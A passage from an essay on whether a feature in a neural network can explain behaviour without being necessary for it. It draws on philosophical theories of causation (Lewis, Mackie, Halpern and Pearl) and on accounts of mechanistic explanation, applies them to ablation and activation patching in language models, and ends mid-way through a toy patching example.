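We usually explain an event by its causes, and a natural test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. If that test is right, a feature cannot explain behaviour that the model would have produced without it. But philosophers and legal scholars have long known of cases where the test seems to give the wrong answer. *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), a dissertation that defends a minority view, describes the test's failure as a "widely accepted dogma". Replacements for the test differ in which unnecessary factors they count as causes.

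### Dependence and chains of dependence

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) says that an event e *causally depends* on an event c if both occurred and e would not have occurred without c. To decide whether e would have occurred without c, we consider the possible situations without c that are most like the actual one, and check whether e occurs in them. Lewis holds that causal dependence is enough for causation but not required for it.

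Preemption shows why. In the earlier backup example, the model would still have preferred "Mary" without feature A, because feature B would have taken over. Lewis handles such cases by following the process step by step. Suppose A acts through an intermediate feature M:

M = A

B = 1 − A

L = 4·max(M, B) − 2

With A on, M is 1, B is 0 and L is 2. If M alone were missing, A would still keep B off, and L would be −2. So the answer depends on M, and M depends on A. Lewis calls this a *causal chain*, and he counts c as a cause of e whenever a chain of dependence leads from c to e, even if e would have occurred without c.

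Lewis argues that if M had been missing, A would still have occurred but failed to produce M, because that is the smallest departure from what actually happened. He rejects the objection that A would have been missing too and B would have taken over, because it reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. Researchers create the situation Lewis describes when they edit an activation in a network, because everything earlier in the run stays as it was.

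Wright and Puppe (2016) point out in *Causation* that the solution works only if the main cause shuts off the backup before the last step. In the earlier example, Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle if Suzy's had vanished in mid-air, so the breaking doesn't depend on any stage of her rock's flight. The same problem arises if both rocks hit at once. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them, but Wright and Puppe say that almost everyone else regards each event as a cause. Lewis later responded to doubts about preemption with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls a fairly radical revision.

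### Parts of a sufficient set

Another approach is to ask which conditions were sufficient for the effect. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know that the fire could have started in another way, and that the short circuit would not have started it without flammable material nearby, or if there had been a working sprinkler in the right place. The short circuit was neither necessary nor sufficient for the fire, but it was part of a set of conditions that was sufficient and would not have been sufficient without it.

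Mackie calls this an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In the standard case, the effect P occurs if and only if

(A and X) or Y

Here X stands for the other conditions that A needs, and Y for all the other ways P can come about. Neither A nor X is enough alone.

For A to have caused P on a particular occasion, Mackie also requires that A and X were present and that every alternative in Y that does not include A was absent. Cases of overdetermination fail the second requirement. If two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same time, each is redundant, and Mackie thinks we would hesitate to say of either that it caused the death.

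Several sufficient sets may be present as long as A belongs to all of them. In Mackie's example, an injury stops a cricketer from batting and also from taking a vital catch. Either failure alone was enough to lose his team the match, so the team would still have lost if he had done only one of the two. But it would not have lost without the injury.

Mackie changed his mind about preemption. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones commit a crime that their boss would otherwise have sent others to commit. In 1965 he accepted that their actions caused the crime, because the other route to the crime required their absence and so was never complete. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007) reports that by 1974 Mackie denied this and allowed only that their actions were a "producing cause", a status that almost any physical influence on an event would have.

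In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that can identify a cause even when alternative causes are present. It counts a condition as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS) of conditions that were actually present. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to Mackie and to a nearly identical test by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, both are causes. One fire, the fuel and the wind form a sufficient set without the other fire, but the fuel and the wind alone do not.

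The test excludes backups only if it requires every condition in the set to have actually been present. Wright and Puppe describe a victim who drinks a fatal poison with no antidote. An attacker then beheads the victim before the poison can kill. The poison guaranteed death within hours, but the process of dying from it never finished, so the beheading is a cause of the death and the poison is not.

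### A majority of three

In the case of the two fires, each cause would have been enough without the other. A feature can also be dispensable when it would not have been enough. Suppose three features can each be on (1) or off (0), and

L = 2(A + B + C) − 3

| Features on | L | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 3 | Mary |
| Two | 1 | Mary |
| One | −1 | Tom |
| None | −3 | Tom |

When features A, B and C are all on, removing any one of them leaves the model's answer, "Mary", unchanged, but no feature can produce that answer alone. A and B together are enough to produce it, whether or not C is on, and the pair is no longer enough if either is removed. A is therefore an INUS condition and passes Wright's test.

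Feature A fails Mackie's test for having caused this particular answer, because B and C were also on and are enough without it. B and C fail for the same reason, so on his test none of the three caused the answer. We could call all three together the cause, but any two of them would have been enough.

Later INUS theories clarify the sense in which A makes a difference. De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, describes a requirement that there be two possible situations, one with both A and the effect and one with neither. A's partners must be present in both situations, and the other sufficient sets must be absent from both. For A as the partner of B, the two situations are:

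- A and B on, C off: L = 1
- B on, A and C off: L = −1

A determines the answer in these two situations, but neither is the actual run, where C is on. These theories are about which kinds of factor cause which kinds of effect, so A can meet their requirement even though removing it from the actual run would not change the answer.

### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes using equations like those above. They also look at what would happen if a factor changed, but they allow some of the other variables to be held fixed. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, sets out the version that Halpern published in 2015. A set of variables S is a cause of an outcome if:

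1. The outcome actually occurs.
2. Some change to S would prevent the outcome while some other variables (possibly none) stay at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of S meets these conditions.

If S contains several variables, each of them is *part of a cause*.

The 2005 form of the earlier definition is more permissive because it allows the other variables to be held at values they did not actually have. To limit this, it requires that the outcome still occur when S keeps its actual values, whether all or only some of the other variables take their new values.

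In the example where either feature suffices, A and B are both on. Under the earlier definition, we can hold B at 0. Then L is 2 with A and −2 without it, so A is a cause. Under the 2015 definition, B has to stay at 1 unless we include it in S, so changing A alone has no effect. Changing both lowers L to −2, so A and B together are the cause, and A is only part of it.

In the backup example, the answer depends on A if B stays at its actual value of 0, so A is a cause under both definitions.

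In the majority case, the earlier definition lets us turn C off, and A then decides the answer. The 2015 definition doesn't allow this, so the smallest sets that can change the answer are pairs, and A is in two of them.

The table shows whether A counts as a cause of the answer "Mary" under each test. The Lewis entry assumes that A acts through an intermediate step.

| Test | Either suffices | Backup | Majority |
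|---|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on A | No | No | No |
| Lewis's chains | No | Yes | No |
| Mackie (1965) | No | Yes | No |
| Wright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern and Pearl (2005) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern (2015) | Part of a cause | Yes | Part of a cause |

Apart from the simple test, all of them agree about the backup example. The disagreements concern factors that were active at the same time.

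### Difference-making and explanation

Strevens connects Mackie's approach more directly to explanation. Every event has countless physical influences. Even a bystander's gravity slightly affects the molecules in a poisoned man's body. To understand his death, we need to know which influences made a difference to the fact that he died.

The test is to write down a set of true conditions that together entail the effect, then delete one of them. If the rest no longer entail the effect, that condition made a difference. Deleting the statement that A was on leaves open whether A was on or off, so it is different from denying the statement.

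The description doesn't have to mention everything, either. In Strevens's example, a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball while his grandmother stands ready to throw another if he fails. If the description includes her plan, his throw is redundant. But a description that leaves out her plan also entails that the jar breaks, and it needs his throw to do so. One such description is enough to make his throw a cause. Her readiness is not a cause, because a description in which her ball breaks the jar would have to include something false, such as that she threw it.

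If entailment were the only requirement, irrelevant facts could count as part of an explanation. Suppose a vizier poisons the sultan's wine, and someone at court sneezed earlier. We could replace the statement about the poisoning with two others: that the person sneezed, and that either the person did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine. Both are true, and together they entail the poisoning, so the sneeze becomes essential to the description. Strevens therefore requires each step in the entailment to correspond to a real causal connection. Those connections have to come from the laws of physics or, for a network, from its weights, because the test does not identify them.

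Strevens also sketches a way to handle overdetermination by deleting details as well as whole conditions. If two men each throw a blade through an intruder's heart, we can reduce the description to "a thrown blade struck the heart", which is true of both throws and doesn't identify either. By the same reasoning, the explanation in the majority case would be that at least two of the three features were on, without specifying which.

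According to James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), an explanation identifies factors and specifies how the effect would change if someone intervened on them. We can therefore use it to answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In the majority case, we can use the formula for L to work out that the margin would have been 1 without A, and that the model would have answered "Tom" if both A and C had been removed. A belongs in this explanation because the answer depends on it under some of these changes, though removing A alone would not change the answer.

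De Souter contrasts Woodward's account, which defines causation in terms of interventions, with INUS theories, which try to define it from regular patterns alone. Intervention is itself a causal idea, which is an objection to Woodward's account for someone who wants to define causation without causal terms. The objection matters less for explaining a network, where researchers already know how to intervene.

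### Objections

These definitions may count too many things as causes. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that tests based on sufficient sets could find that a defendant caused a harm even when the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The majority case has this form. Lewis's chains have a different problem, because they make the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival in the earlier example of the hiker who ducks.

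The verdict can also depend on which values a variable may take. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under the earlier Halpern and Pearl definition, Jane is a cause, because her half would have been decisive if Julie had also given half. Under the 2015 definition, it depends on Julie's options:

- If Julie could only have given a half or a full dose, Bob lives only if both women give less. Jane is then part of a cause.
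- If Julie could also have given nothing, that change alone would have saved Bob. Julie is then a cause by herself and Jane drops out.

Yet in both versions Jane did the same thing and the same poison entered Bob's body. Researchers make a similar choice when they decide which values an ablated feature may take.

Wright's test has a related problem, which is that its result depends on how Julie's dose is described. As Dyrkolbotn applies the test, Jane is not a cause, because any sufficient set must include Julie's dose, which is enough without Jane's. But it is also true that Julie gave at least half a dose. If the set includes only that fact about Julie, Jane's half is necessary for the set to be sufficient, and Jane counts as a cause.

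Describing conditions loosely in this way can turn even a tiny contributor into a cause. Add a weak feature D to the majority case:

L = 2(A + B + C) − 3 + 0.1D

If every feature is either on or off, D never matters, because two of the others are enough without it and one is not enough with it. But suppose C can take any value from 0 to 1. C is actually 1, so it meets the condition of being at least 0.475. Together with A and D, that condition guarantees that L is at least 0.05. Without D, L could be −0.05. D is now a necessary element of a sufficient set, although it supplies only 0.1 of a total of 3.1.

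Dyrkolbotn prefers to treat anything that makes a causal contribution as a cause, which avoids having to decide how much poison is enough to count. But we then learn very little about how important something is from knowing that it is a cause. The size of a feature's contribution is therefore at least as informative as the fact that it is a cause.

Philosophers have not settled how to treat overdetermination. Mackie thinks ordinary usage gives no clear answer, and Strevens's proposal does not determine which of the two throws was the cause. INUS theorists have not finished their definition even for cases without overdetermination. De Souter argues that the strictest recent theory needs a further condition, because it cannot always identify the right causal structure from the patterns that structure produces. So no existing definition is enough by itself to settle whether a redundant feature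 is a cause.

### What a dispensable cause can explain

In law, whether someone caused an injury is a separate question from whether it would have happened anyway. Wright and Puppe describe a limit on liability that can protect a defendant who caused an injury if the victim would almost certainly have suffered the same injury from something for which nobody is legally responsible.

Similarly, people who ask why something happened may want to know different things. Suppose someone asks why the model in the majority case answered "Mary". If they want to know what was enough to produce the answer, A is part of an explanation, together with either B or C. But A doesn't explain the answer if they want to know which single feature was necessary for it, because none was.

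They may instead want to know why the margin was 3 rather than 1. A was necessary for the larger margin, though not for the answer. In the example where either feature suffices, A does not explain the size of the margin, because L would have been 2 with or without A.

Wright and Puppe warn against making a cause look necessary by adding detail to the effect. If we describe an injury as the injury of a person wearing a hat, the hat becomes necessary for it. We can legitimately explain the margin if the question was about the margin from the start, but we can't substitute it for the answer after an ablation has left the answer unchanged.

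A factor can also contribute to an effect without explaining why the effect occurred in one case and not another. Mackie notes that radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer when he had not had it before, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Likewise, a feature that is equally active on two prompts may help produce both answers without explaining why they differ.

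Finally, someone may want to know how the effect came about. The philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a world in which forces act only over extremely short distances. A particle at rest starts to move, and only one other particle has come close enough to affect it. We then know that the collision caused the motion, even if we don't know what would have happened without it. In the backup example, A explains the answer in this sense, because only A produced it. B, which was off, explains only why the model would still have answered "Mary" without A.

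## Do accounts of mechanistic explanation require parts to be necessary?

A mechanistic explanation of a behaviour has to include the parts of the system that helped produce it and leave out the rest. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when touched on the head, and an explanation of this response includes some of the worm's neurons and muscles but not other parts of its body. Philosophers of science use the term *constitutive relevance* for the relation between a mechanism and the parts that belong in the explanation. They disagree about what the relation is, but on most of their accounts, a part can be relevant even if the behaviour would have occurred without it.

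### Mutual manipulability

The best-known account comes from Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Craver based it on two kinds of experiment that neuroscientists already use. In one, they change a part and record what the whole system does. In the other, they set the whole system going and record what the part does. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the account as three conditions. The activity of X is relevant to the behaviour of a system S if:

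1. X is part of S.
2. Some change to X's activity changes S's behaviour.
3. Some change to S's behaviour changes X's activity.

A touch-sensitive neuron in the worm meets the second condition if disabling it stops the worm from backing away. It meets the third if it fires when someone taps the worm's head and the worm backs away.

The second condition does not require X to be necessary, because it requires only that some change to X makes a difference. In the earlier example, where either of two features is enough for the answer "Mary", removing feature A does not change the answer, but adding A to a run that has neither feature does. However, the conditions have to hold in the circumstances we want to explain, and it is debatable whether a run with neither feature is one of them.

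A part that fails one of the conditions may still be relevant. Craver and colleagues insist that Craver offered the conditions only as sufficient for relevance. He also gave a separate test for irrelevance. For any part X of the system:

conditions 2 and 3 both hold → X is relevant

neither condition 2 nor condition 3 holds → X is irrelevant

If only one of the conditions holds, the account does not settle the case. One such case is a feature that is reliably active during a behaviour but that researchers can change without changing the behaviour.

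Some philosophers read the account more strictly, so that a part has to meet all the conditions. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, states it as an "if and only if" definition. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that only the strict reading fits how Craver used the account. For example, blood flow in the brain increases while people perform mental tasks, but people can still perform the tasks when the increase is prevented. Craver therefore ruled out the increased blood flow as part of the mechanism.

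The same argument would rule out many redundant parts. Krickel notes that different components of a mechanism may be interchangeable, so some changes to a component may not affect the behaviour. An account of relevance must therefore distinguish redundant parts from mere side effects, since removing either may change nothing.

### The charge of incoherence

Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini have argued that the account is incoherent because of its definition of a "change". Craver relied on James Woodward's idea of an *ideal intervention*. To test whether X affects Y, a researcher has to change X in a way that can affect Y only through X. If the intervention also changes Y directly, we can't infer from a change in Y that X affects it.

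The third condition therefore calls for an ideal intervention on the behaviour of the whole system, to see whether a part responds. But the behaviour of the whole consists of the activities of its parts, so nobody can change it without changing at least one part. The critics consider three ways to make sense of such an intervention:

- It changes the whole, which then changes the part.
- It changes the part, which then changes the whole.
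- It changes both separately.

The first two options treat a whole and its own part as cause and effect. Most philosophers in this debate reject that, and an example from Lewis illustrates why. Saying a whole sentence does not cause someone to say the first half of it. The third option breaks the rule for ideal interventions. Krickel describes the result as a dilemma: either constitutive relevance is a kind of causation, or the required interventions are impossible.

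Craver and colleagues reply that the critics have misunderstood the experiments. They describe the behaviour as a process that runs from input to output. An experimenter who "intervenes on the whole" supplies the input, such as a tap on the worm's head. The tap comes before the neuron fires, so it can be an ordinary cause of the firing.

This description fits language models well. The input is the prompt, the output is the answer or the logit difference, and the features and attention heads are the working parts in between. Activation patching never requires a researcher to change the whole computation independently of its parts, so the charge of incoherence does not apply to it.

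### Matched experiments

Craver and colleagues replace mutual manipulability with four conditions, which they call *matched interlevel experiments*. They hold that a part is relevant if all four are met:

- *Inhibition:* when experimenters supply the input but suppress the part, the output changes or does not occur.
- *Stimulation:* when they activate the part directly, the output occurs.
- *Activation:* when they supply the input and the output occurs, the part is active too.
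- *Matching:* the part's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all these experiments.

The matching condition excludes effects that arise only at unnatural levels of activity. For instance, stimulating the worm's touch neuron too strongly can kill it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never does. Similarly, strengthening the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B had a clear effect only beyond the feature's ordinary range. By these conditions, the experiments therefore establish neither that the feature is relevant nor that it is irrelevant.

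How close the inhibition condition comes to necessity depends on how researchers describe the output. In general, the condition requires only that suppressing the part changes the output. But if they describe the output as either on or off, suppressing the part has to turn it off. The name features in GPT-2 small meet the general version, because removing one lowers the logit difference. They fail the on/off version if the output is the model's answer, because removing one usually leaves the answer the same.

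### Parts that the experiments miss

Craver and colleagues say that their experiments can miss relevant parts. The first of their two examples is a pair of kidneys. Both normally help regulate the concentration of the blood, but either can do it alone. If a surgeon removes one, the concentration stays the same unless the body is under heavy strain. The removed kidney was part of the mechanism, but the inhibition experiment does not detect it.

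The second example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the axle between the pedals turns. Without it, pedalling would not move the bicycle. But a researcher can't make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket, and the bracket doesn't change when someone pedals. These experiments don't reveal the bracket's role because it has to stay the same for the mechanism to work. The nearly constant neurons that Yavuz studied in Qwen3-0.6B may be similar, since the model relies on them staying at their usual level.

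Craver and colleagues treat the experiments only as evidence that a part is relevant. On their view, a part is relevant because it lies *causally between* the input and the output, meaning that the input helps produce the part's activity, which helps produce the output. Two working kidneys both meet this description, regardless of what removing one would do.

Craver and colleagues do not define "helps produce" as making the output more likely. Wesley Salmon objected to such definitions with cases like a ball that goes into the goal off the referee's head. The bounce may have made a goal less likely, but it was still part of how this goal came about. Craver and colleagues leave open what production is, especially in mechanisms that work by inhibition, so it is unclear how to classify GPT-2 small's negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name.

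The account is clearer about dormant backups because it is about particular events. In the earlier backup example, feature A is active and keeps feature B off. A lies between the prompt and the answer "Mary", but B does not, because B produced nothing on that occasion.

### What does "causally between" mean?

Baumgartner and Casini accept that the new proposal no longer relies on impossible interventions. But they argue that "causally between" is ambiguous, and they consider three possible meanings.

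It could mean that the part is on a causal path from the input to the output. Combining the activation experiment with either inhibition or stimulation is enough to show this, so the other experiment and the matching condition seem pointless. Being on a causal path also doesn't guarantee that a part makes a difference to the output. For example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain level makes hair grow. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, taking it makes no difference to hair growth, even though each step in the path is a real causal relation.

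It could instead mean that an effect of the input actually reaches the output through the part. Baumgartner and Casini show that, on this reading, a part can pass all the experiments without being relevant. In their example, simplified here, the input always turns on feature G, and feature F's role depends on background conditions.

| Background | What turns F on | What produces the output |
|---|---|---|
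| 1 | The background itself | F and G together |
| 2 | Only an experimenter | F alone |
| 3 | The input | G alone |

In background 1, suppressing F prevents the output. In background 2, activating F produces the output. In background 3, supplying the input activates F, and the output occurs. F passes all three experiments, and its values match. But the input never affects the output through F, because the input does not affect F in backgrounds 1 and 2, and F does not affect the output in background 3. An interpretability researcher could make this mistake by ablating a feature on one set of prompts, steering it on another and recording its activity on a third.

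They recommend a standard test that avoids the problem. Researchers keep the background the same and block the other route by holding G at its value for the original input. They then change the input. If the output still changes, the effect must have passed through F.

Baumgartner and Casini say this test easily handles the kidney case. It also works for the two features that are each enough for "Mary", if the prompt turns both on. Researchers can start from a prompt that activates neither feature, hold B at 0, and switch to the prompt that normally activates both. The logit difference rises from −2 to 2, so A transmits an effect of the prompt even though removing A alone would change nothing.

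The result is less clear in the earlier majority case, where the model needs at least two of three features to answer "Mary". If researchers hold B and C at 0, turning on A raises the logit difference from −3 to −1, but the model still answers "Tom". The test shows A's effect on the logit difference but not on the answer. To see an effect on the answer, researchers would have to let either B or C turn on as well.

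The third possible meaning would also include parts that affect the process without being affected by the input, such as the bottom bracket. Baumgartner and Casini object that such a part is not causally between anything, since pedalling does not affect it. If everything the process needs counts as a part, so do gravity and mild weather. We could exclude these by counting only parts of the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues had dropped the requirement that a mechanism's parts belong to a larger object.

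Baumgartner and Casini also complain that the proposal turns constitutive relevance into a kind of causation. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) agrees that the proposal reduces constitutive relevance to *causal mediation*, in which an input affects an output through something in between, but does not see this as a loss. It argues that mechanistic explanations are powerful because researchers have good methods for studying complex causal structures, not because such explanations involve a special relation between parts and wholes. This disagreement matters little for dispensable features, because an effect can pass through several mediators at once.

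### Two rival accounts

Mark Couch (2011) and Jens Harbecke (2010) apply Mackie's idea of an INUS condition to the parts of a mechanism. As Craver and colleagues summarise their view, a component belongs to a collection that is sufficient for the behaviour but would not be sufficient without that component. For example, one kidney, with its blood supply and whatever else it needs, is enough to regulate the blood. The rest of that collection would not be enough without the kidney, but a similar collection containing the other kidney would also work.

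Craver and colleagues think this idea may help with redundant mechanisms, but they say someone still has to connect it to their own account, because it concerns types of mechanism and theirs concerns particular events. The difference matters for dormant backups. A backup head belongs to a collection that can produce the answer, so it could count as part of that type of mechanism even on a prompt where it did nothing.

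Baumgartner and Casini defend a different account, the *No De-Coupling* theory. It turns their objection to mutual manipulability into a definition. If nobody can change the behaviour of a whole without changing at least one of its parts, this may be exactly what distinguishes parts from causes. On their theory, something is relevant if it belongs to at least one set that meets four conditions:

- *Parthood:* what the members of the set do is part of the behaviour in space and time.
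- *Coupling:* everything that causes a change in the behaviour also causes a change in at least one member.
- *Minimality:* removing any member from the set would break the coupling.
- *No de-coupling:* the coupling still holds when researchers take further causes of the behaviour into account.

Baumgartner and Casini conclude that both kidneys are relevant, though perhaps as members of different sets. The bottom bracket is not relevant, because nothing that changes the pedalling also changes the bracket. The minimality condition excludes only members that the set does not need in order to track changes in the behaviour, so a set can include a redundant part, one that the behaviour would continue without.

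To test whether a set meets the conditions, researchers look for something that changes the behaviour without changing any member of the set. Suppose an edit changed GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" but left all three name movers as they were. The name movers would then not form a complete set, but each could still belong to a different complete set. Baumgartner and Casini accept that researchers can only gradually build up evidence that something is irrelevant, by repeatedly failing to find a set that includes it and meets the conditions.

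The table applies each account to the two examples, assuming that changing one kidney alone has no effect on the blood.

| Account | One of two working kidneys | Bottom bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability, as a sufficient condition | No verdict | No verdict |
| Mutual manipulability, as "if and only if" | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Matched experiments | No verdict | No verdict |
| Causal betweenness | Relevant | Relevant, according to its authors |
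| INUS account of parts | Relevant | Relevant |
| No De-Coupling | Relevant | Not relevant |

Only the strict reading of mutual manipulability excludes the kidney. Necessity isn't always enough for relevance either, because two of the accounts exclude the bracket even though the bicycle can't move without it.

### Dispensable parts in biology

An organism often seems normal after geneticists *knock out* (disable) one of its genes, but they do not usually conclude that the gene does nothing. A related gene may produce a similar protein, or other genes may have become more active to compensate. The gene may also matter only in conditions absent from the laboratory, such as hunger or infection. Researchers can test these possibilities by knocking out two genes together or changing the conditions.

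Biologists also distinguish redundancy, in which copies of the same structure do the same job, from *degeneracy*, in which different structures do it. The genetic code is degenerate because different three-letter sequences can specify the same amino acid. Such structures often share only some of their functions, so each may be dispensable in one situation and necessary in another. A single ablation on one kind of input can't show whether two features are related in this way.

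The effect of removing a part can also depend on how long the system has to adjust. In the zebra finch experiments mentioned earlier, sudden silencing made a brain region seem necessary for song, but the birds recovered from permanent damage to the same region, which made it seem dispensable. The region may still have contributed to song before the damage, because a brain can reorganise over time. Ablating a feature in a language model is more like sudden silencing, because the weights do not change and the network can respond only within the same run.

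An experiment on mice shows how researchers can study redundancy directly. The mice had to wait before making a movement, and during the delay, activity in an area of motor cortex on each side of the brain predicted the movement. Hu and colleagues give three possible explanations. Each side might maintain its own activity, both might maintain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other.

When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it on the other side. Comparing the two results showed what each side contributes and how they are connected, whereas silencing one side alone might have made that side look unimportant.

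Neuroscientists often describe neurons as "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour if silencing them prevents it and stimulating them triggers it. In 1978, Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss proposed this as the standard for a *command neuron*, a neuron responsible for starting a particular behaviour. The proposal was controversial, partly because few neurons seem likely to meet the standard. If two neurons can each start the behaviour, neither is necessary, so neither would qualify.

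Calling a neuron "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour also claims more than the experiments show. In logic, A is necessary and sufficient for B only if B occurs exactly when A does. Silencing a neuron tests one direction of this relation and stimulating it tests the other, each under particular conditions. Stimulation may trigger the behaviour only because the rest of the nervous system is intact.

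Craver and colleagues identify a further ambiguity in the word "necessary". If a behaviour is the process that leads from an input to an output, calling a part necessary for the behaviour can mean either that the output depends on the part or that the part belongs to the process. If one kidney is missing, the two can't filter the blood together, but the remaining one can still filter it. Likewise, a feature may be necessary for the way a model reached its answer without being necessary for the answer.

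### Neural networks as mechanisms

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms, to describe a network's functional organisation, or how its relevant components work together. Researchers divide a capacity into simpler functions (*decomposition*), find the components that perform them (*localisation*), and sometimes rebuild the mechanism from what they have learned (*recomposition*).

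Their main example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers identified neurons that detect curves and traced the connections back to the input. Early neurons respond to simple edge-like patterns, which later neurons combine into lines and then into curves. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. To rule out that the neurons detect particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial images. The neurons responded to curves of any colour, filled or unfilled. One researcher then set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original.

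The handmade circuit is evidence that the proposed parts, organised in this way, are enough to detect curves. It does not show that InceptionV1 would stop detecting curves if one of those parts were removed. Kästner and Crook still regard the study as a successful mechanistic explanation. They consider a component relevant because of the function it performs alongside the others, and do not require it to be irreplaceable.

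*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies the same approach and considers a stricter standard from Craver's 2007 book. By this standard, a complete mechanistic explanation includes every causally relevant part and operation. This favours including dispensable parts, because an explanation that left out a redundant contributor would be incomplete.

No explanation of a large network currently comes close to this standard. Rabiza therefore treats explanations of networks as *mechanism sketches*, which deliberately omit some details, such as how the hardware carries out each calculation. A more serious difficulty is that large networks may not divide neatly into parts. If each component's behaviour depends heavily on many others, an explanation in terms of separate parts may work only for small sections of the network. It may then be hard to say what any one part contributes,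 whether or not that part is necessary.

### Does a gapless causal chain require necessity?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it seeks. These explanations have four properties:

- *Model-level:* they concern the network itself, not the larger software system that uses it.
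- *Ontic:* they refer to things that really exist in the network, not just to useful simplifications.
- *Causal-mechanistic:* they identify the process that produces the behaviour.
- *Falsifiable:* evidence could show them to be wrong.

A causal-mechanistic explanation, they say, provides a continuous causal chain "without any unexplained gaps". A chain can be continuous even if its links aren't necessary for the result. Breaking a link breaks that chain, but another chain can still produce the same result. In the backup example, feature A produces an intermediate feature M, which produces the answer "Mary". The chain from the prompt through A and M to the answer has no gaps, even though B would have produced the same answer without A.

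Knowing that a feature is necessary also doesn't guarantee an account of every step in the mechanism. An ablation may show that a model can't give an answer without a certain feature, but not what happens between that feature and the output. A researcher could therefore know every necessary feature without having a mechanistic explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs. It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it also gives closely matching activations at each layer:

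sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for every layer i

Explanatory faithfulness compares sᵢ, the activation that the explanation predicts at layer i, with xᵢ, the model's actual activation. If two features are active and either is enough for the answer, an explanation that omits one of them can still predict the right answer, but it will predict the wrong activations in the layer where the missing feature should be. Omitting a feature merely because it is dispensable therefore makes an explanation less faithful.

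However, matching a layer's activations is not enough to identify the relevant parts, because the layer also contains activity unrelated to the behaviour, which a perfect match would include. Researchers still need to find out which activity the model uses to produce the behaviour.

For this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets all of them:

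- *Information:* a probe can predict the property from the activations.
- *Use:* removing the information from the activations would make the model perform worse on the relevant task.
- *Misrepresentation:* putting the information into the activations for an input without the property would make the model more likely to treat the input as having it.

The use criterion comes closest to requiring necessity, but it is weaker because removing the information only has to worsen the model's performance, not eliminate the behaviour. The result also depends on how much of the model's activity researchers test. If other features carry the same information, removing a single feature may have no effect, so that feature fails the test. Removing the information from the whole layer may still reduce performance sharply, in which case the layer passes. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the unknown-entity feature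 had much less effect than removing another direction in the same layer.

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the idea behind the use criterion is that representations cause the model's behaviour. The test is stricter than that. When either of two features is enough for an answer, several of the theories of causation discussed earlier count each as a cause or as part of one, but removing either feature alone would not make the model perform worse.

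## When does a successful intervention fail to explain?

If a feature can help explain a behaviour without being necessary for it, the feature can't be ruled out just because the behaviour continues after it is removed. Some other standard has to exclude features that explain nothing. That standard can't be whether intervening on a feature changes the output, because researchers can also change a model's behaviour through parts that had no role in producing it.

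### Dormant pathways

Researchers sometimes find a feature by training a direction to have the effect they expect. In *distributed alignment search*, they adjust a direction v until patching along it changes the output as their hypothesis predicts. To patch from run A into run B, they compute

h′ = h(B) + (p(A) − p(B))·v

Here v has length 1, and p(A) and p(B) are the projections of the two runs' activations onto v. The component of the activation at right angles to v keeps its value from run B.

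Such a patch can work by opening a route that the model was not using, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show. A patch along v can change the output only if the two runs differ along v and later components respond to v. But these two properties can come from two unrelated directions. A *disconnected* direction differs between the runs, but no later component responds to it. A *dormant* direction could change the output, but has the same value in both runs. The direction halfway between them has both properties:

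v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) ÷ √2

A toy network from this debate shows how the patch works. It takes a number x, passes it through three hidden units and outputs x again:

hidden units = [x, 0, x]

output = 0·(first unit) + 2·(second unit) + 1·(third unit) = x

The first unit is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third passes x to the output. Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along v = [1, 1, 0] ÷ √2:

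1. The projections are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so they differ by 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this difference by v gives [2, 2, 0].
3. Adding that to [1, 0, 1] gives [3, 2, 1].
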